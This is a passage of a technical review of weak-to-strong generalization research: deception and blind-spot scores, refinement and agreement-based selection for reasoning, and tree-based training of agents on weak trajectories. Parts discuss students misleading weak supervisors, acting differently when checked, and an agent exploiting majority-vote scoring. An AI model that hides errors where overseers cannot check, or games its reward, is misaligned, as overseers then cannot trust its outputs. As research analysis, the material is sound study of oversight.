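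A student that only copies its supervisor would also get a high absolute deception score, although a measure of deception shouldn't give a high score to imitation. All the student's errors are the supervisor's errors, and when the supervisor is wrong, its confidence in the correct answer is below 0.5, so every such case counts as unknown to it. If the ceiling model gets 100 of these cases right and has a confidence of at least 0.75 on 70 of them, the student's score is 0.70.

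A stronger model knows more of the cases where weak labels are wrong, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this cause from active deception. They therefore base their main claim on the experiments with conflicting goals, where they can use the student without conflict as a reference.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* gives another reason why errors could increase with ability: strong students are good at fitting the wrong labels they receive. This is in tension with the 2023 finding that larger students agreed with their supervisors less. Neither explanation requires the student to intend to mislead.

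### Later work on blind spots

Osooli and colleagues kept the word "deception" but changed what it measures. Their blind-spot score is the share of a student's errors that it makes confidently while its supervisor is unsure. In terms of their confidence measure C, a case counts if

$$C_{\text{student}}<0.5-\tau\quad\text{and}\quad |C_{\text{supervisor}}-0.5|<\tau$$

With τ = 0.25, a case counts as a blind spot if the student's confidence is 0.10 and the supervisor's is 0.55. If the supervisor's confidence is 0.20, the case doesn't count, because both models are confidently wrong. Yang and colleagues would have counted this as a case the supervisor doesn't know. The blind-spot score also doesn't require a ceiling model or a conflicting goal.

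Here are the results for the four combinations of supervised finetuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), all with Llama models. RL used human preferences for the supervisor and the supervisor's labels for the student.

| Supervisor, student | PKU-SafeRLHF: variance | PKU-SafeRLHF: score | HH-RLHF: variance | HH-RLHF: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, SFT | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
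| SFT, RL | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.162 |
| RL, SFT | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| RL, RL | 0.088 | 0.457 | 0.050 | 0.073 |

The variance of the student's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot score across the eight settings. The correlation was 0.89 when the researchers excluded the extreme setting, which had a blind-spot score of 0.457. They call the result exploratory because they had only eight settings.

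Part of this correlation follows from the definition, because a student only counts as confidently wrong when its confidence falls below 0.25, and confidence that hardly varies will rarely fall that far. A variance of 0.014 is a standard deviation of about 0.12, so if the average confidence is near 0.5, the 0.25 threshold is about two standard deviations away. With a variance of 0.088, it is less than one standard deviation away. High variance is a useful warning that a student makes extreme judgements, but it isn't independent evidence about why those judgements are wrong.

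The score also depends on how the supervisor was trained. On HH-RLHF, a student trained with RL scored 0.162 under an SFT supervisor and 0.073 under an RL supervisor, although its variance was higher under the RL supervisor. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the score was much higher under the RL supervisor. Osooli and colleagues conclude that blind spots depend on the dataset and on where the supervisor is uncertain. They did not test whether any student intended to mislead its supervisor.

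The appropriate remedy depends on the cause of the errors. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) replace weak labels with the student's own answers when the student seems to know the answer. They use a separate dataset with true answers to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own label. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

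On three text tasks, with Qwen 1.8B supervising Qwen 14B, this raised PGR from 45% to 71%, from 18% to 41% and from 21% to 45% compared with naive finetuning. The tasks were ordinary science and reading questions, with no conflicting goal. If students fail under conflict because weak labels provide too weak a training signal, their own labels could strengthen it where the supervisor lacks knowledge. But if students intended to mislead their supervisor, the same method would let them write their own training labels in the cases the supervisor can't check.

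### Experiments that could separate intent from weak gradients

Shuffling the supervisor's confidence would test the explanation based on the loss. Researchers could keep the response that each weak label favours but randomly swap the confidence levels between labels, so that a label of 0.9 might become 0.6. If confidence in the labels causes the errors, the conflict should now produce errors on training cases with low shuffled confidence, regardless of the supervisor's original confidence. If the errors stay on the cases where the original confidence was low, something else is responsible. It could be intent, or those cases may just be harder.

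Changing the conflict weight a would give a sharper prediction for the explicit conflict with soft labels. The boundary between trapped and rescued cases is w = 0.5(1 + a). With a = 0.25 it moves to 0.625, so training pairs with labels between 0.625 and 0.75 should recover. With a = 1 it moves to 1, and even confident labels should not rescue a case that starts on the harmful side. If the student were intentionally hiding errors from the supervisor, there would be no reason to expect these particular boundaries. Yang and colleagues tried a = 0.25 and found lower deception scores, but they used preference optimization and hard labels, where the formula doesn't apply.

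Without new training, researchers could compare test cases on which the student without conflict had similar confidence, say between 0.50 and 0.60, and check whether the conflict causes errors more often on those the supervisor doesn't know. If it doesn't, the conflict changed the student's least confident answers, and the supervisor's knowledge had no separate effect. If it does, low confidence alone can't explain the pattern. A second test could make the conflicting goal something harmless, such as a preference for responses with fewer commas. A student has no evident reason to conceal that preference, so a similar deception score would count against intentional deception.

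Each of these controls can only rule out a simpler cause, so none would demonstrate intent. Evidence of intent would require a student that behaves differently when someone is checking. To test for this, researchers could have a supervisor review some answers and penalise the errors it finds. They would give the student a reliable sign of which answers will be reviewed, then compare the same cases with and without the sign. A student that answers correctly with the sign but fails without it, on cases where the supervisor could have caught the error, would come much closer to the ordinary meaning of "deception".

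## Written answers and chains of reasoning

A supervisor that writes answers gives the student whole paragraphs to learn from, rather than the one label per example that a text classifier gives. Naive finetuning trains the student to reproduce everything in those paragraphs, including the tone, the steps of the argument and the conclusion.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) includes a problem in which Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. (This Yang is not the lead author of the deception study.) The supervisor, a small model, left out the doubling, added 10 and 5, and answered 15 instead of 25. Finetuning trains the student to predict each word from the words before it. After "10 + 5 =", the best prediction is 15, so the student's skill at arithmetic supports the wrong answer. Only the few words that leave out the doubling conflict with what the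 student would otherwise predict.

The confidence loss is hard to apply to written answers. It rounds the student's prediction to a class and trains the student toward that class, but a written answer has no fixed set of classes. The loss could instead round the student's prediction for each next word, but a good solution can begin in many ways, and confidence about the next word is poor evidence that the conclusion is right. When Lyu and colleagues adapted the loss to chat answers as a comparison for MACPO, it scored about the same as naive finetuning.

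### Chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues tried one generative task, chess puzzles from lichess.org, in which the model had to write the best move in a given position. The weak label was the supervisor's single most likely move, so it carried no information about the supervisor's confidence. The task is close to classification because a move, though written as text, has no style and no visible steps.

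Naive finetuning recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the text tasks it rose. A rising ceiling can lower PGR by itself, but the students' accuracy also levelled off. Some students of very weak supervisors scored lower after training on the weak labels than before it, a loss that a positive PGR would not show.

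Bootstrapping worked better on chess than on any other task in the 2023 paper. Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. Accuracy then kept rising as the student got larger, and the largest students gained most. The team used true answers only to train the first supervisor and to score the results. They left more complicated generative tasks to future work.

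### Refining the supervisor's answers

A supervisor can answer in the right way but get the facts wrong. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) built a theory around this case in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. Their main example is teaching a strong model to talk like a pirate. They told the small model Falcon-7B to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in character but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

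Their argument against naive finetuning uses linear regression. Each way of answering is a vector of weights. The target is one such vector, β\*, and the supervisor β_w is an imperfect copy of it. The untrained student β_s is a blend of many ways of answering, in which the target has only a share α. Finetuning is brief, so it moves the student only part of the way towards the supervisor. On average, the student ends up at

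$$\hat\beta = \gamma\,\beta_w + (1-\gamma)\,\beta_s$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, grows with the amount of finetuning. The squared distance of this average from the target is

$$\gamma^2\varepsilon_w^2 + (1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon_s^2 + 2\gamma(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)(1-c)$$

Here ε_w² and ε_s² are the squared distances of the supervisor and the untrained student from the target, and c is the inner product of β_w and β\*, which measures how closely they align. (The paper's bound includes only half of the last term, so it is still a valid lower bound.) None of the terms can be negative, so the two models' errors never cancel out.

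The student can still beat its supervisor. With ε_w² = 0.4, ε_s² = 0.5, α = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the best choice of γ is about 0.57, and the student's squared distance is 0.27. It does better than both the supervisor and its former self, as many students did in 2023, but it never reaches the target, however much weak data it gets. The student in this model can represent the supervisor exactly, which is the case in which the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not guarantee any gain.

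The proposed remedy, refinement, has the strong model rewrite the training answers.

1. Have the weak supervisor answer a set of questions.
2. Put a few of these questions and answers into a prompt as examples. The persona experiment used five at a time.
3. Add one of the remaining questions to the prompt and let the untrained strong model answer it. This new answer replaces the supervisor's.
4. Finetune the strong model on the questions and the new answers, without the examples.

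When its prompt contained example answers in pirate speech, GPT-3.5 Turbo named Paul Newman and answered like a pirate. The theory treats this as Bayesian inference about the intended way of answering. Suppose the strong model would answer like a pirate one time in 1,000 without examples, and each example is ten times as likely to come from a pirate as from anyone else. After five examples, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the intended answer is a pirate's. In the regression model, the weight on wrong ways of answering shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. It shrinks more slowly when the supervisor is weaker, meaning c is lower. If c falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the prompt needs four times as many examples.

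### Personas, mathematics and analogies

Four small models supervised GPT-4o mini on the pirate task. GPT-4o then graded the student's answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style, on 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, two public test sets. These are averages over the four supervisors:

| Method | TruthfulQA, content | TruthfulQA, style | AlpacaEval, content | AlpacaEval, style |
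|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Outsiders can't change the loss that OpenAI uses to finetune its models, so Somerstep and colleagues imitated the confidence loss by including every question twice in the training data, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the strong model's own. The student kept its facts but learned little of the persona. Bootstrapping passed on both the persona and the supervisors' poor content. Naive finetuning also lowered content scores well below those of the untrained model. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could list words that rhyme with "instruct" before naive finetuning, but afterwards it only said, in the voice of a pirate, that it would list them.

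These results show that refinement can separate style from facts, but the task made this easy. The researchers had told the supervisors which persona to use, and the strong model had already learned both the facts and how pirates talk in films. One sentence of instruction could have conveyed everything it had left to learn from the supervisor.

Mathematics is harder because the supervisor lacks the skill it is teaching. On the GSM8K dataset of school word problems and the MATH dataset of competition problems, finetuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on weak solutions often made it substantially worse, while finetuning on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o mini gained little from either, though it still did better with refined solutions. GPT-4o judged the reasoning and the final answer against an answer key, but only on test questions.

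In a third task, the supervisors explained science by analogy, and their answers were often wrong or uninformative. Refinement again preserved content quality, but it transferred less of the style than naive finetuning did. Style scores improved with a variant in which the strong model first describes the supervisor's style in one sentence and then follows that description.

One task was about representing women in male-dominated jobs, and its training answers were biographies of famous women with factual errors. When the strong model had to infer the intended values from these biographies, it inferred harmful ones, presumably because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements. Asking it to improve one biography at a time worked better. GPT-4o mini's accuracy score was 8.76 before training, 6.81 after naive finetuning and 8.77 after training on the improved biographies. After that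 last training, 98% of its short stories were about women, compared with 92% before. But GPT-4o had written correct biographies and then inserted the errors, so this "weak" supervision came from a capable model.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student outperforms the strong model that received no weak supervision. This is a stricter test than a positive PGR, and the weakest chess results of 2023 would fail it.

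### Why refinement may fall short

Four members of the same team, with one new co-author, later argued that their own remedy has a built-in limit. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, describe the refined answers with this formula:

$$\hat q(k) = \sum_{k'} q(k')\,P(k\mid k')$$

q(k') is the share of target answers given in way k', and P(k | k') is the probability that the strong model answers in way k after seeing weak examples of way k'. If every target answer should be in a pirate's voice, but the strong model adopts that voice only 90% of the time, a tenth of the refined answers are out of character. Collecting more refined answers doesn't change that proportion, and the student learns it.

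In the 2024 theorem, the error shrinks exponentially as the number of examples in the prompt grows. The objection is compatible with this because it applies when the prompt is fixed and the amount of training data grows. A longer prompt should therefore help, if the strong model can use it as well as the theory assumes.

The 2025 paper also describes an idealised procedure that would reach the target.

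1. Separate the strong model's answers statistically into different ways of answering.
2. Do the same with the weak supervisor's answers, and record how often it uses each way.
3. Match each of the supervisor's ways to the most similar one of the strong model's.
4. Combine the supervisor's proportions with the strong model's versions of the answers.

The supervisor thus determines only the kind of answer, and none of its wording reaches the student. This works if the ways of answering differ in the statistics and the supervisor's errors are too small to cause a wrong match. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematics.

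A simple version of the method was tested on GPT-4o mini, on the assumption that the model's answers mixed a desirable and an undesirable persona. The method grouped the answers by similarity and finetuned the model on the group closest to the weak answers. The finetuned model learned the desirable persona and kept its accuracy. Naive finetuning lowered accuracy, and refinement passed on the persona only in part. However, a suitable group of answers existed from the start, so weak supervision was needed only to select it.

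On GSM8K, refinement helped GPT-3.5 Turbo more than naive finetuning did, but less than training on GPT-4o's solutions, which the paper uses as a stand-in for the best possible result. However, GPT-4o is a stronger model, and its solutions may have taught GPT-3.5 Turbo something new. Part of the remaining gap may therefore be impossible to close by elicitation alone.

### Selecting solutions by agreement

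Yang and colleagues also start by putting weak solutions into the strong model's prompt, but they then use the supervisor's answers as a check. The student was Llama 2 70B, and its supervisor was Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. Each supervisor had trained on worked solutions to half of the problems, and the student received only the questions from the other half.

1. The supervisor writes a solution to each question.
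2. The untrained student solves the same questions, with four randomly chosen weak solutions in its prompt.
3. If both reach the same final answer, keep the question with both solutions. Otherwise, set it aside.
4. Finetune the student on the solutions that remain. On GSM8K, a second round repeats the selection with the newly trained students.

Agreement between the supervisor and the student is good evidence that an answer is correct, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the supervisor is right 25% of the time and the student 56%, independently of each other. Both are then right on 14% of questions and both wrong on 33%. If two wrong answers match once in 20 times, about 89% of the shared answers are correct. In two-way classification, two wrong answers always match.

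The real figure was close to this. Gemma scored 25% on GSM8K, but when it and the student agreed on an answer, that answer was correct 88% of the time. For the other two supervisors, the figures were 90% and 92%. Selecting solutions by agreement worked almost as well as selecting them with an answer key. After one round of training on the selected weak solutions, the students scored 43%, 54% and 66%, compared with 46%, 54% and 68% when the researchers kept every weak solution with a correct final answer.

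However, correct answers don't guarantee correct steps. GPT-4o checked samples of the selected weak solutions and found errors in 20% to 27% of them. The student therefore still trained on many solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

Agreement between the models was a much less reliable sign of a correct answer on MATH. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor, fewer than half of the answers they agreed on were correct. With the other two supervisors, so few solutions passed the filter that the researchers added some on which the models disagreed.

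### Learning from wrong solutions

The second stage uses the solutions that the first one discarded. The student answers each question ten times, and if at least six of its answers agree, the method treats that answer as correct. It then builds preference pairs from weak solutions and the student's own. If a weak solution reaches a different answer, it becomes the rejected response, and a student solution with the majority answer becomes the preferred one. If the weak solution reaches the majority answer, it becomes the preferred response, and a student solution with a different answer becomes the rejected one. The student then trains on these pairs with DPO or ORPO, a related method.

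The table shows accuracies in percent. The ceilings and three of the MATH scores for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were calculated from the PGRs that the paper reports.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's score | Naive student | After first stage | After second stage, ORPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 63.9 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 | 72.0 |
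| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| MATH | Llama 2 7B | 4.4 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 11.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| MATH | Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 17.0 | 17.8 |

Naive finetuning recovered between 8% and 22% of the gap on GSM8K, and on MATH one student fell below its supervisor. After both stages, students recovered at least 80% of the gap on GSM8K and at least 70% on MATH. The evidence for the second stage is weaker on MATH, where ORPO's gains amount to between 5 and 11 of the 500 test questions. DPO lowered all three scores on MATH.

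The weak model's solutions mattered in the second stage, when the student trained on preference pairs. With Llama 2 7B as supervisor and pairs built entirely from the student's own solutions, the student scored 62.4% on GSM8K, no better than before that stage. On the hardest MATH problems, students also outscored the ceiling model, but that model had only imitated correct solutions, and a fair ceiling would also have trained on preference pairs.

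The student's score after the first stage comes more from prompting than from training. With four of Gemma's solutions in its prompt, the untrained student already scored 56.5% on GSM8K, slightly more than after the first stage. Without examples, it scored at most 18.4%. The naive student, trained on all 7,000 weak solutions, scored 29.0%, so it beat the untrained model prompted without examples but fell far short of the same model prompted with four.

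Burns and colleagues had seen something similar on text tasks, where prompting their largest students with a few weak labels worked about as well as naive finetuning, or better. They suspected that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, since a prompt works best when the model has seen similar tasks before. If so, methods that begin with a prompt, such as refinement and selection by agreement, could lose much of their advantage on abilities that no human has written about.

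Yang and colleagues found that prompting alone brought out most of Llama 3 70B's ability on GSM8K and MATH, which left little for training to elicit. They turned to OlympicArena, a set of much harder problems, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as supervisor. The supervisor scored 11.8%, the naively finetuned student 12.5% and the student after both stages 15.7%. The test had 313 questions, so the full method solved ten more than naive finetuning. They did not do a ceiling run because the training problems came without solutions.

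### Answer checking in later reasoning work

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the program uses an answer key, the student learns from ground truth and the supervisor is no longer weak. *SwS* avoided this by using reference answers from a less accurate teacher and its own form of selection by agreement.

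*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* stays closer to the 2024 design by finetuning students on written solutions to GSM8K and MATH instead of rewarding correct answers. Its prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a fixed phrase before the final answer, so a program can find and compare the answers.

Wen and colleagues' AI agents received scores based on the true answers. The second stage of *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* uses no ground truth, but it relies on the most frequent answer usually being right, which one of those agents also exploited. The student therefore supplies much of the judgement that the supervisor is meant to supply.

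Selection by agreement also needs short final answers that a program can compare. Good explanations of the same idea rarely match word for word, and a wrong proof of a theorem ends in the same statement as a correct one. For such tasks, someone would have to check the steps. Yang and colleagues tried supervising the steps in early experiments, but the weak models made so many errors in them that the students improved only slightly.

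## Agents acting in simulated environments

An agent is a language model that works in rounds. It chooses an action, such as clicking a button on a web page, receives a description of the result and chooses again. The record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last result, is a trajectory. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, trained strong agents on the trajectories of weaker ones, including those that ended in failure. (Ye was also the lead author of the 2024 pilot study on safety and toxicity.)

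The agents work in three simulations. In WebShop, they search an online shop for a product that fits a request. In ScienceWorld, they carry out simple experiments, such as testing whether an object conducts electricity. In AlfWorld, they do household tasks, such as heating something and putting it away. The simulation scores each attempt when it ends. WebShop and ScienceWorld give partial credit between 0 and 1, while AlfWorld gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ye and colleagues used these scores during training to identify which of the weak agent's attempts had gone well, and afterward to compare the finished agents.

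### Turning attempts into a tree

The method has five steps.

1. Finetune the weak agent on expert demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt each training task several times, with different sampling settings so that the attempts vary.
3. Merge attempts that begin the same way. Two steps become one node of the tree if the agent took exactly the same action after similar observations. Where the actions differ, the tree branches.
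4. Attach the environment score to the end of each attempt.
5. Train the strong model on the tree, either with pairs of branches (Tree DPO) or with one path that a search picks out.

In an invented example, a customer wants a red cotton shirt in size M, and the weak agent makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Search | Opens | Before buying | Environment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "red cotton shirt" | Cotton shirt | Selects size M | 1.0 |
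| B | "red cotton shirt" | Cotton shirt | Nothing | 0.6 |
| C | "red cotton shirt" | Polyester shirt | Nothing | 0.2 |
| D | "shirt" | Blue shirt | Nothing | 0.0 |

The tree branches in three places. At the search step, the branch for "red cotton shirt" contains attempts A, B and C, which have an average score of 0.6, and the branch for "shirt" has a score of 0. On the results page, the branch for the cotton shirt averages 0.8 and the branch for the polyester shirt averages 0.2. On the cotton shirt's page, selecting the size leads to a score of 1.0 and buying immediately leads to 0.6.

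Tree DPO makes a preference pair at each of these branchings, so the student learns to prefer the better search, the better product and the selection of a size. A pair of whole attempts chosen at random would be less informative. Attempts A and D differ in all three decisions, and their scores don't show which one mattered. The loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(\tau^+)-r(\tau^-)\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi_w\big)$$

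where τ⁺ and τ⁻ are the better and worse continuations together with their shared beginning. The score r is the one implicit in DPO, and it rises as the student makes the actions in a trajectory more probable. The second term keeps the student π_s close to the weak agent π_w, and β sets how strongly.

The alternative is Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play board games. It walks through the tree many times, and at each branching it takes the child with the highest value of

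$$\frac{r}{c} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{c}}$$

Here r is the total score collected through that child, c is the number of visits to it and C is the number of visits to its parent. The first term is larger for branches that have scored well, and the second is larger for branches the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has gone through "red cotton shirt" three times, for a total of 1.8, and through "shirt" once, for 0. With γ = 1, the values are 0.60 + 0.68 = 1.28 and 0 + 1.18 = 1.18, so the search takes the first branch again. If that visit ends at the polyester shirt and scores 0.2, the values become 1.13 and 1.27, and the search goes to "shirt" next.

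After enough visits, the method starts at the root and follows the child with the highest average score at each branch. In the example, this selects attempt A, which the student then learns to imitate through ordinary finetuning.

Ye and colleagues' method merges attempts only where they share a beginning, so every complete path through the tree repeats the actions of one real attempt, though the written thoughts along the way may come from several. They describe the chosen path as combining the best nodes of the tree, but the search can only select among the weak agent's attempts and can't produce a better one. It may not select the best attempt either, since a branch with two attempts that scored 0.6 has a higher average than a branch with attempts that scored 1.0 and 0. The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, a student that imitates the highest-scoring attempt at each task without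 using a tree.

### Llama 2 7B supervising Llama 2 13B

These are average environment scores, multiplied by 100:

| Environment | Supervisor | Strong model, expert demonstrations | Student, Tree DPO | Student, tree search | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.1 | 51.0 | 53.2 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 41.2 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 58.2 | 56.9 |
| AlfWorld | 44.8 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 57.5 | 59.0 |

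Both students beat their supervisor in every environment, and they beat a copy of the strong model finetuned on expert demonstrations. The paper tests each student against that expert-trained copy over five runs with different random seeds, and reports p-values of 0.0003 for Tree DPO and 0.0001 for tree search. It doesn't report which environment the test used.

The table has two candidates for the reference that PGR needs. The expert-trained copy is closest to the strong ceiling of 2023. The model that Ye and colleagues call the ceiling had a second round of training, in which DPO taught it to prefer expert trajectories to its own attempts. PGR depends heavily on the choice:

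| Environment | Tree DPO, against the ceiling | Tree search, against the ceiling | Tree DPO, against the expert-trained copy | Tree search, against the expert-trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| AlfWorld | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

On WebShop, the tree-search student scored 9.8 points higher than its supervisor. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.88 when measured against the ceiling, which is 11.2 points above the supervisor, and 2.5 when measured against the expert-trained copy, which is only 3.9 points above. The second figure doesn't show that weak supervision was 2.5 times as good as expert supervision, because the expert-trained copy saw one kind of successful example and never learned from environment scores, whereas the student learned from attempts sorted by those scores. A fair reference would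 be the same strong model trained with expert demonstrations and the same scored exploration.

Some percentages in the paper's text don't match its results. The paper reports that Tree DPO's largest gain over the weak agent is 4.3%, but the gains calculated from the scores are 13% on WebShop, 25% on AlfWorld and 34% on ScienceWorld. The 4.3% figure is the gain over the expert-trained strong model on WebShop. The paper also reports that students recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance, but this doesn't match any of the scores. The reported gains of 11.6% and 11.7% for tree search over the expert-trained model are correct.

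The paper's success rates are also easy to misread. On WebShop, the supervisor has a success rate of 87% but an average reward of 47.1. If success required a full score, the average reward would be at least 87, so success must be defined more loosely, perhaps as any completed purchase.

AlfWorld is easier to interpret because every task ends in success or failure. The test set has 134 tasks, and all the reported scores correspond to whole numbers of solved tasks, which is consistent with single runs. The supervisor solved 60, the expert-trained copy 69, the Tree DPO student 75, the tree-search student 77 and the ceiling model 79. Differences of two or three tasks between the top models could easily be due to chance, but a lead of 15 or more over the supervisor is less likely to be.

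On ScienceWorld, whether the tree-search student beats the ceiling depends on the size of the tree. The student scored 58.2 with six attempts per task and 57.6 with five, but only 54.9 with seven, two points below the ceiling. Ye and colleagues report the score from the best of these settings in their main results.

### Other models and the random-pair test

The gains held up for newer and larger students. Llama 2 13B, which had been the student, now supervised Llama 3 8B, a smaller but more capable model, and Qwen2.5 7B supervised Qwen2.5 14B:

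| Student | Environment | Supervisor | Strong model, expert demonstrations | Tree DPO | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | WebShop | 51.0 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | ScienceWorld | 53.6 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlfWorld | 51.5 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | WebShop | 65.5 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AlfWorld | 58.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 65.7 |

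With Llama 2 70B as the student, tree search scored 4.5 to 5.3 points higher than the expert-trained copy. The gain over expert demonstrations recurs across these experiments, but none of them includes the stronger kind of ceiling model, so they don't show how much of the possible gain the students achieved.

To find out whether the tree mattered, Ye and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on randomly matched pairs of complete attempts at AlfWorld tasks, ordered only by score. This student solved 81 of 134 tasks (60.4%), compared with 80 (59.7%) for the expert-trained copy, 83 (61.9%) for Tree DPO and 88 (65.7%) for tree search. The researchers take this as confirmation that branch pairs are more informative than random ones. That is plausible, but Tree DPO solved only two more tasks than the student trained on random pairs. Tree search has a clearer lead, although it differs from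 both kinds of DPO in its training loss as well as its data.

A weaker supervisor helped less. On WebShop, Llama 3 8B with tree search scored 65.3 when supervised by Llama 2 13B and 63.7 when supervised by Llama 2 7B. Attempts by an agent that averages 47.1 still raised the score above the 60.8 that a model reaches after expert demonstrations. The explanation depends on what the student started with and who judged the attempts.

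### The student's starting point

The paper denotes the student by π_s but doesn't specify whether this is the pretrained model or the copy already finetuned on expert demonstrations. The difference matters because the finetuned copy would have received ground truth before any weak supervision began.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that Tree DPO training starts from the expert-trained weights. First, Tree DPO usually scores just above the expert-trained copy. On WebShop, for example, the expert-trained Llama 3 8B scored 60.8 and Tree DPO scored 61.3 under Llama 2 7B, while Qwen2.5 14B went from 71.7 to 72.3 under its own supervisor. A student that had never seen a demonstration would have little reason to finish so close to that score repeatedly. Second, the paper argues that when the preference pairs carry no information, Tree DPO "naturally reduces to the SFT strong model", meaning the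 expert-trained copy, which makes sense only if training starts there. However, Ye and colleagues describe the supervision as purely weak and stress that it needs no additional human annotation. Anyone building on the results should check the released code to see which weights the training loads.

If the students did start from the expert-trained copy, its score is their baseline and can't serve as a ceiling, so the PGR of 2.5 is meaningless. The tree-search student scores 9.8 points higher than its supervisor on WebShop, and 3.9 of those points would then come from expert demonstrations and 5.9 from the weak agent's scored attempts.

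The claim that Tree DPO falls back safely on the expert-trained copy also conflicts with the printed loss. Without informative pairs, only the KL term remains, and it pulls the student towards the weak agent. This can leave the student worse than the expert-trained copy, as in the paper's ScienceWorld test, where raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the student's score from 54.9 to 49.2, compared with 53.6 for the copy.

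The paper's theorem has a related problem. It assumes that some policy π\* is better than the expert-trained copy and agrees with every preference pair. The proof then arrives at a bound of the form

$$R(\pi_s) \ge R(\pi^*) - \zeta\Big(\beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_w\big) + \text{sampling error}\Big)$$

where R is the average environment score and ζ is a constant. The sampling error shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but the KL term does not. The final theorem nevertheless places the KL divergence inside the part that shrinks, so the guarantee looks stronger than the proof allows. The proof also assumes that a student that fits the preference pairs better will earn higher environment scores. That is reasonable when the environment has ordered the pairs, and it is exactly what one couldn't assume if a weak judge had done so.

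### Weak exploration with a reliable judge

In the 2023 experiments, the weak supervisor's labels determined which answers counted as correct. In the agent experiments, the weak model only produces attempts, and the environment scores them. Both training methods depend on these scores, tree DPO to order each pair and tree search to choose a path.

A reliable judge can turn a mediocre agent into a good source of examples. The Llama 2 7B supervisor solves about 45% of AlfWorld's test tasks. If it solved training tasks at the same rate and its attempts at a task were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.55⁶, or 97%, chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts. The true figure is lower because an agent's attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, but the student still learns from selected attempts that are far better than the supervisor's average. PGR compares the student with that average,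 even though the student's supervision comes from the weak agent and the environment together. The selected attempts may well score higher than the student does.

The weak agent's attempts may also be better than its test scores suggest because it explored the training tasks, possibly including ones whose expert solutions it had learned from. The paper doesn't describe a split between the two sets of tasks, whereas Burns and colleagues kept them separate.

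When the environment scores each attempt, nobody has to rely on the weak model's judgement. This removes the hard part of supervising a more capable system, which is that the supervisor can't tell good work from bad. The score still provides less information than an answer key would have in the 2023 text tasks. Because those tasks had only two possible answers, a key marking each weak label right or wrong would have let the student reverse the wrong labels and obtain the ground truth. Knowing that an attempt failed in an environment doesn't reveal what would have worked.

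The same division of labour appears in reasoning research. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) describes W2SR-P, which trains stronger students on a weak model's solutions after a check has verified them. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* had no such check and used agreement to estimate which answers were right.

The study also leaves open whether the attempts had to come from a weak agent. ETO, one of its comparison methods, further trained the expert-trained Llama 2 13B on preference pairs from the model's own exploration. The resulting model scored 52.0 on WebShop, 54.9 on ScienceWorld and 53.7 on AlfWorld. These scores are slightly below those of Tree DPO, but ETO doesn't use the tree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the weak agent's contribution. Testing that would require building the same trees from the strong model's own attempts.

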